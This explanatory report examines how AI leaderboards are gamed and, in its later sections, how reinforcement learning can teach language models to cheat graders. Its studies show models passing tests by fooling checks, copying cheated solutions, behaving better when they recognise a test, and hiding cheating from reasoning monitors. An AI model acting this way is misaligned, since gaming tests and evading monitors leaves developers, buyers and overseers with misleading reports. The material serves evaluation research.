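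In one of their examples, two developers compete equally on two abilities, such as coding and mathematics. The first is four times as effective at improving coding, and the second at improving mathematics. Once each has invested one unit in its strength, further investment would initially raise the first developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit in coding and 1/36 per unit in mathematics. Investment costs 1/18 per unit, so the developer has no reason to invest more in either. The same holds for the second developer with the abilities swapped, so both stay specialised. But different strengths don't guarantee different models. In another example, two developers with very different methods end up with almost the same balance of abilities.

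Raman and colleagues looked for such patterns in ratings from LM Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared each developer's best model in eight categories, after allowing for its overall strength and the difficulty of each category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for instance, were always better at creative writing than expected from their overall strength. In the other 75 combinations, the developer moved from one side of its expected level to the other at least once. Overall specialisation grew and then declined.

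Developers also tended to catch up where they were weak. Each additional ten points by which they trailed the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and some of the catching up may have been gaming.

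In Chen and colleagues' game, this crowding would make matters worse, because a smaller gap usually takes less effort to close. Whether it leads to more gaming also depends on how the rewards change. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader accounted for 70% of the text that users processed. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers sharing the traffic, a measure that gives more weight to larger shares, grew 2.7-fold. If customers spread their business like this, moving up one place may bring little extra business, so developers have less reason to compete for it. But OpenRouter represents only part of the market, and its figures don't cover investors or the press, who may still care a great deal about who comes first.

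## How much has gaming distorted real AI leaderboards?

Gaming has inflated scores on several well-known AI leaderboards, and in at least one case it gave a developer a higher rank than its released model achieved. It is less clear how often gaming has changed the order of models, because most of the evidence is about scores.

Much of that evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, the source of the ratings that Raman and colleagues studied. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. In each "battle", a user votes on answers from two anonymous models. The operators turn the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from paired contests. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, excluding ties.

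### Counting private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, audits this leaderboard, covering about two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there, and they began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of those models less often than its rivals.

The audit's best-known finding is that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. The leaderboard's published data leave out private tests, so Singh and colleagues ran a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The script prompted each anonymous model to identify itself, and the researchers attributed the model to the company named in the reply. They counted 27 models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, and could not identify another 14. Including the separate leaderboard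 for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43.

These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin. Some of LMArena's own test systems said they were ChatGPT. One passage places all 27 Meta variants in March, although the audit's log shows two of them in battles in February. The researchers also could not see the private variants' scores, so they had to use other methods to estimate the benefit of testing so many.

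### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score. Each score equals the variants' true level plus a random error. A single variant has a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard deviation too high, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 27 does. On average, the best score is 2.0 standard deviations above the true level.

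The gain in points depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on *n* votes between evenly matched models has a standard deviation of about 347/√*n* points, which gives these results:

| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of the score | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
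| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

A lead of 13 points means winning only about 52% of battles, but it can be worth several places where models are close together.

Both sides roughly agree on the effect of luck. By the same arithmetic, the top scorer among 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 14 points by chance. Singh and colleagues get 18, using a formula that overstates the average maximum, while LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives around 11.

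The larger figures people cite come from a simulation in which the variants also differ in quality. The audit reports the simulation's result inconsistently. One summary gives an increase of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give an increase of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena correctly objected that the result depends on how much variation in quality the researchers assumed.

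The objection leaves open whether the practice is harmful. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best of 27 will score about 42 points above the average variant. Only about four of those points are luck, and the other 38 come from voters really liking that variant more. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that voters like most may not do users' work best, and any of the 38 points that come from pleasing voters without being more useful are gaming.

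Singh and colleagues also tried selective submission on the real leaderboard. They entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The first result is ordinary noise, as LMArena pointed out. If the published margins of error are the usual 95% intervals, two entries of the same model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single pair of models. The experiment does show that noise alone can move a model several places, so a developer that picks the better of two scores can gain rank without improving its model.

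A developer also gains more from testing many variants privately if its rivals don't do it. In another of the audit's simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger rival by testing many variants while the rival entered only one. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's systems could handle. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

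### Unequal access to the test's questions

Developers that run their own models receive every question the leaderboard sends to those models. From each developer's share of battles, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of these questions and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%, and another 41 models, which are fully open-source, received 8.9%. LMArena objected to a similar figure for open-source models because it left out open-weight ones, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to count as open.

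The leaderboard also showed some models far more often than others. On 31 January 2025, one of Google's private models appeared in 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled (52 of 152). The highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These figures come from the most extreme days in small samples, so they exaggerate the usual difference. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

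Past questions are useful because some come up again. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on about 166,000 examples each, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. An OpenAI model compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

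| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted 112% gain comes from this experiment, in which the win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points from 23.5%. It does not mean that access to the data doubled anyone's score on Chatbot Arena. LMArena objects that the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained to do well on one of the two measures.

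The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But a model could become much better at answering everyday questions without scoring higher on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A test with new questions from people who don't use the Arena would have been more informative.

### What the operators changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several later reforms. In July 2025, Arena limited how often very common questions count. This limit and related filtering of duplicates removed about 10% of votes. Arena also began weighting battles to offset differences in how often models appear. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

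New votes reduce the part of a selected score that came from luck. If the early votes stay in the calculation, a 13-point advantage due to luck in the first 3,000 votes will shrink to about 6.5 points after 3,000 new votes, and to about three after 9,000 new votes. However, new votes from the same kinds of users don't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to those users.

Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit each developer to, for example, three at a time. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* include no such limit. Developers can still withdraw private variants, and they receive the results privately. But Arena now publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when a first place is uncertain.

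Some errors in the ranking have nothing to do with gaming. The audit found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the researchers retired one model and changed the mix of questions halfway through. The final order differed from the one they got when all four stayed in. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

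### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place with a score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the ranked model was an experimental version adapted for conversation, and that Meta had released a different version.

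The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. Neowin reported that this version ranked below rivals that were months old.

Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and one of its executives denied manipulating Llama 4 to score higher. But Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* explains that many people assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one tested on LMArena. Whatever Meta intended, a customer who chose Llama 4 by its rank would have got a different model from the one that earned it.

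This is clear evidence that the rank changed, because the same leaderboard tested both versions. It is weaker evidence that voters are easy to fool. They may have had good reasons to prefer the experimental version, and the released version might have ranked low for reasons unrelated to style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its conference abstract that one developer tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second. People often link this finding to the episode, but the researchers had no scores for the private variants, so they could not show that Meta had chosen the experimental version by comparing all 27 and keeping the best.

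The operators have since closed this loophole. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model it has not yet fully released must confirm in writing that it will release the same version that is on the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that if the two versions differ, the operators will remove the model until they can retest it.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

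SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after engineers removed faulty tasks from a larger set. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and hidden automated tests check whether its fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company dropped the benchmark partly because some of its checks reject correct work. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). One task's checks required a specific function name that its description never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly and all the other tasks were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

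The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about every task, in up to 15 exchanges each. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

The two problems make each other worse. A model that has seen the original repair may know the unstated function name, while an equally skilled model that has not seen it will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, but in one, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

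OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. Its audit did not measure how much of each company's score came from memory, so it does not show that any model ranked too high. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should publish leaderboard scores without an audit trail that records how people checked the benchmark and what they did to limit leaks. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone could remove the flawed tasks and see whether the ranking changed.

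OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that advice five months later. By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had checks that accepted incomplete repairs. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the checks required.

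OpenAI's first audit found fewer and less serious cases of contamination on the newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But developers have still reported signs of memorisation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI warned of them alongside its own score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote with Claude Opus 4.7.

Earlier coding tests had the same weakness. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' performance on problems that closely resembled their training data with performance on problems that did not. On two popular benchmarks, the difference was between 32% and 62.5%. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since common exercises appear in training data more often and may also be easier.

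### Practising for the type of question

Practising for a test can also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the test's questions. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared open models released before and after November 2023. On MMLU and GSM8K, the newer models scored higher than older models originally trained with the same amount of computing power. After the researchers gave all the models the same practice for each test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

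Older and newer models trained with similar amounts of compute had done about equally well on the usual versions of two other tests, ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models pulled ahead. The content was the same, so the newer models seem to have been better at handling the format.

Those models are now several generations old, but later work supports the main finding. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks rank models much more similarly once every model has had the same practice. Xiao and Cheng, by contrast, found that contamination hardly changed the order of models from about the same period. These results suggest that unequal practice for the test distorted rankings of those open models more than memorised answers did. It is unknown whether this also holds for the largest commercial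 models.

### Why older leaderboards held up better

Heavy use of a test does not always spoil its ranking. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed largely the same. Gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones, whereas one would expect smaller gains if developers had merely been tuning to the old test. Recht's team attributed the fall mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

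In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their scores repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but separate test data decided the final result. The public and final scores were usually close, and the researchers found little sign that repeated checking had misled entrants by much.

Hardt attributes the difference with language models to their training data. Everyone who competed on ImageNet in its early years trained on the same images, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data, often from much of the public web, and can include as much practice for a test as they like, so a higher score can come from better preparation for that test. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" but thinks they can be repaired.

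The ImageNet and Kaggle results also show why a fall in scores on new questions is poor evidence of gaming by itself, since the new questions may be harder. Comparing ranks is more informative, because harder questions can lower every model's score without changing the order.

### Has copying the winners spread gaming?

None of this evidence shows other developers copying a successful developer's method, so it does not establish that selection is making gaming more common.

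The SWE-bench audits suggest that each company could have absorbed the answers without copying the others, because the benchmark's tasks come from public software projects that many developers use for training. The 2024 comparison of older and newer models comes closer to showing a trend, since newer models had apparently been trained more for the tests. But developers could have added that training because they had read the benchmark papers and wanted higher scores, which would produce the same pattern as copying the leaders.

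Chatbot Arena could have helped developers with an early lead keep it and pass the benefit on to their next models. Its operators showed leading models to users more often, which gave those models' developers more questions to train on, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that training on such questions can raise scores on similar tests. As of April 2026, Arena still allowed for showing leading models more often. To find out whether this has mattered, researchers would need to know how much Arena data each developer used in training, and whether the resulting models improved as much elsewhere as they did on the leaderboard.

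## Does selection during training produce models that cheat on tests?

Training can make a model cheat when cheating earns reward, and in experiments it has done so within a few hundred steps. Researchers can establish this more easily than the spread of gaming among companies, because they can train the same model under different conditions and compare the results. It is less clear how much cheating remains in the models that companies sell. In recent tests, cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%.

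### How a laboratory can pass cheating on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program called a grader scores each attempt. Training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader gives high scores to some cheated answers, training makes that kind of cheating more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

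Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the grader's tests 40% of the time, and a cheating attempt passes 90% of the time. In each round, the laboratory keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to produce the same mixture. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows by a factor of 90/40, or 2.25, per round. If cheating starts at 1% of attempts, it reaches 57% after six rounds and 97% after ten. Its share doesn't grow if the task is easy enough that honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, or if the model never tries cheating.

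Engineers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If late gains in score come from cheating, engineers who keep the best-scoring checkpoint will keep one that cheats. The next model may then start from that checkpoint or learn from its answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents this kind of inheritance for a harmless habit. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more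 often than its predecessor because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

Selection inside a laboratory is much faster than selection among companies, and it doesn't depend on random changes, since training calculates which adjustments will raise the reward. A model that starts from another's weights inherits nearly everything, whereas a company that copies a rival may learn only part of its method. A laboratory could produce a cheating model without ever looking at a leaderboard. But its engineers can read the model's answers and repair the grader, which a customer who buys by rank can't do.

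### Experiments that reward passing a test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a number puzzle in which they could measure cheating exactly. A model earned reward if an automatic check accepted its answer, but a model could fool this check. The researchers also had a second, reliable check, which they did not use in training. They trained eight small open models with reinforcement learning. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

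The researchers then added a common preparatory step, first training the models on a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, though it had not learned to cheat without this step. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

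The cheated solutions in the training data caused the cheating, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Selection by test result had first let the cheated solutions into the training data and then, through reinforcement learning, made cheating more common. In the runs that went wrong, test scores rose while honest success collapsed, so an engineer who kept the top-scoring checkpoint would have kept one that cheated heavily.

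The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the tests it could see, the share that cheated rose from 4% before the training to 41% after it. An AI monitor judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, have studied checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each checkpoint. They trained one on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, even dishonestly, and the other on invented documents implying that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be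 finished only by breaking a promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same researchers compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader supposedly rewarded, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

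The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI sold. The trend also varied between tasks. Following the grader is different from cheating, because a model that follows a good grader will do good work. The danger is that such a model will cheat wherever it expects the grader to accept the result.

### Copying from models that passed

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) shows that cheating can also spread without further training. The researchers trained four small open models on coding tasks with a weak grader that could be fooled, and all four learned to cheat. They then gave other models a few programs that had passed the weak grader, written by one of the cheating models for different tasks. They counted a new program as cheating only if it used a known trick,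 passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

Given ten examples from a cheating Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of the programs it wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Most of the open models also stayed near zero, though Hu and colleagues point out that some may have been unable to reproduce the trick.

They also ran chains in which each model learned from the previous model's passing programs. Across the full set of tasks, cheating gradually became a smaller share of the solutions as honest ones accumulated. On tasks that the models usually failed to solve honestly, cheating persisted in several chains long after the original cheating model was gone, and in one chain it increased. This fits the arithmetic above, since cheating has the largest advantage where honest attempts rarely pass.

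Unlike the evidence from real leaderboards, the experiment showed a case in which copying whatever passed a test spread gaming. But the copying was among AI models working on code, and companies may be more careful about what they copy from one another.

### An audit of 22 models

Experiments with deliberately weak graders can't show how often commercial models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode tried to measure this on Cybench, a benchmark made from past hacking competitions. They ran 22 models on 23 tasks of medium difficulty, each under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read every transcript, a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

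When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once.

Recalculating the ranking from the audit's data without the cheated passes reverses the order of 13 of the 231 pairs of models, and 12 of those 13 involve Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 falls from a tie for second place to eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 stays first, but is now tied with GPT-5.5. The table shows the number of tasks out of 23 for some of the models.

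| Model | Passes, no instruction | Honest passes, no instruction | Honest passes, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

When the researchers told Opus 4.8 not to cheat, it solved 20 tasks honestly, more than any other model (last column). It had evidently been cheating on tasks it could have solved. Deleting its cheated passes therefore understates its capability, although counting cheated passes can overstate what other models can do.

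The same problem affects the overall figures. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap of 15 percentage points between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but honest passes rose to 36.0% when they added the standard instruction. Without an instruction, models passed 42.4% of tasks, excluding Grok 4.20, whose run with the standard instruction failed. Cheating therefore probably raised scores above what the models could do honestly by closer to six points than 15.

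A buyer who picked the four models with the most passes would have got more capability and more cheating, as in the earlier one-round example. Those four averaged 12.3 honest passes and 7 cheated ones, compared with 4.6 and 2.8 for the other 18. Cheating made up about the same share of passes in both groups, and Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic link between how often a model succeeded honestly and how often it tried to cheat.

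Each model did each task only once per instruction. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance, so many of the changes in rank mean little. Chance could explain part of Opus 4.8's drop, since the four models that overtook it did so by only one or two tasks. It is a less likely explanation for the gap of seven honest passes between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had been tied.

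### What instructions changed

The standard instruction to models was to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer elsewhere. A severe version included a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure.

| Instruction | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
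| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

Even with the severe instruction, eight models passed at least one task by cheating. The instructions greatly reduced cheating that used the web, but another kind rose slightly, from 15 tasks to 20. Opus 4.8 went from trying to cheat on 65% of tasks to none, while Qwen3 Coder Next tried to cheat on 17% whatever the instruction.

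Some of the cheating without an instruction may have come from a reasonable reading of the task, since the models had web access and no rule against using it to find solutions. This makes no difference for measurement, since Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, define evaluation cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. NIST's *Background* to the same work adds that such loopholes can in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions, so a leaderboard could favour models that cheat.

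CAISI found successful cheating far less often when it searched its own logs in 2025, though its figures are all lower bounds. On Cybench, models cheated successfully in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they cheated by finding the solution in 0.1% of logs and by fooling the grader in 0.2%. The highest figure was 4.8%, on a private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws.

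Dreadnode's 37.1% figure is a share of passes, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's share of all logs. Dreadnode found cheated passes in 15.4% of all runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure for the same benchmark. Dreadnode tested newer models, gave them search tools and counted any pass that showed signs of cheating, whether or not the model needed to cheat to pass. According to CAISI, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer models in its records, had succeeded on Cybench by looking up answers. Failed attempts to do so were much more common across models and benchmarks.

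### Do stronger models cheat more?

Several of the strongest models cheat very little, which suggests that selection for scores does not always produce cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

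*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Yet in Dreadnode's audit, Anthropic's models tried to cheat more often than any other company's when they had no instruction. The two tests are too different to compare directly, since Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should respect, which may not raise a score. But the wide range of rates among Google's models suggests that a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave.

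Other evidence on capability is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two studies in which stronger models generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception, and a third study that found the opposite. It also cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI reviewer judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution.

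How often a model cheats may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the strength of the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts. According to its summary, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A low cheating rate on tasks that a model can easily do honestly may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on tasks near the limit of its ability, which separate the top places on a leaderboard.

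### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Developers now try to select against cheating. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes many new kinds of reward hacking that appeared late in reinforcement learning. The team improved its system for blocking them, inspected transcripts by hand, and reported that it had effectively eliminated the behaviour. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a flaw in the training tasks that let models see the solutions, which the developers corrected. Such efforts may help explain why some recent models rarely cheat.

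But low cheating rates could also mean that models recognise tests of honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to an artificial task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's lower rate without the added sentence could reflect a real improvement or an ability to recognise the test unaided. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from a public benchmark with a known flaw, although it had rarely cheated in most of peralice's own test environments. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

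Wording can change the results just as much. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model was supposed to play chess using its "own ability". The model used outside help in all 20 games. After Minh Hoang added a definition of "own ability", it used outside help in none of five games. A published cheating rate therefore depends partly on how clearly the test's designers stated the rule.

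Højmark and colleagues explain that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is honest or does whatever the grader rewards, because both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. They also found models that identified a test of whether they do whatever the grader rewards, and gave the answer they expected the evaluators to want.

A developer can penalise only the cheating it detects. In the earlier coding example, suppose the laboratory gives no reward for cheating that it catches. If it catches 60% of attempts, cheating earns reward 36% of the time, less than the 40% for honest work, so cheating declines. But if it catches 90% of obvious cheating and only 10% of subtle cheating, obvious cheating earns reward 9% of the time and subtle cheating 81%. Training would then remove obvious cheating and make subtle cheating more common, while the measured rate of cheating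 fell.

Rogero reports evidence of a similar effect. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps developers detect cheating, but when they also base part of the reward on the monitor's verdict, models can learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, where a program could detect every case of cheating, penalties cut cheating to below 20% and honest performance kept improving.

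## Do buyers and governments really choose by rank?

Companies seem to use public rankings mainly to decide which models to try. They then choose based on their own trials, and many prefer products from suppliers they already use. Governments are harder to generalise about, but South Korea has run a well-documented competition in which a public index counted for a quarter of the marks. In the second round, the government eliminated the developer with the highest score on that index.

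The answer matters because selection can spread gaming among developers only if money, users or computing power follow the scores.

### How companies pick a model

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems already in use or on trial. The interviewed teams took the most powerful models they could get, tried them on their own work and kept whichever did best. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark to evaluate their agents. They relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results.

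Price mattered less than one might expect because even an expensive model cost little to run compared with the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. Some teams also kept using old models because newer ones broke their workflows, so they would not automatically switch to a model that reached the top of a public leaderboard.

These teams probably test more carefully than most buyers. Pan and colleagues found many of them through professional networks and concentrated on agents that had reached real users. The study does not establish how the teams knew which models were the most powerful. Ganhotra argues that anyone choosing a coding assistant relies on leaderboard scores, even if they never open a leaderboard, because the scores appear in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings.

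Surveys of executives give some support to the idea that buyers use rankings as a first filter. According to SaaStr, a publication for software companies, a 2025 survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that companies increasingly consulted outside evaluations such as LM Arena first, though their internal tests remained critical. SaaStr gives no figure for how many did so. Ganhotra cites what appears to be the same survey, of 100 chief information officers, as evidence that benchmark scores are now a routine input. But a16z has a stake in the answer because it had invested in LM Arena, as Midha (2025) announced in *Investing in LMArena*.

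The firm's next survey, reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), suggests that other factors influence buyers. Of 100 executives at large companies, 65% preferred to buy AI products from incumbent suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing, and 81% used or were testing three or more families of models. The sample was not random, and a16z also invests in OpenAI, which came first in the survey's results.

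When buyers prefer their existing suppliers, developers' rewards depend less on rank. Developers then gain less from gaming the metric, but also less from building a better model. Using several suppliers makes any single place in the ranking worth less, as does the spread of business on OpenRouter.

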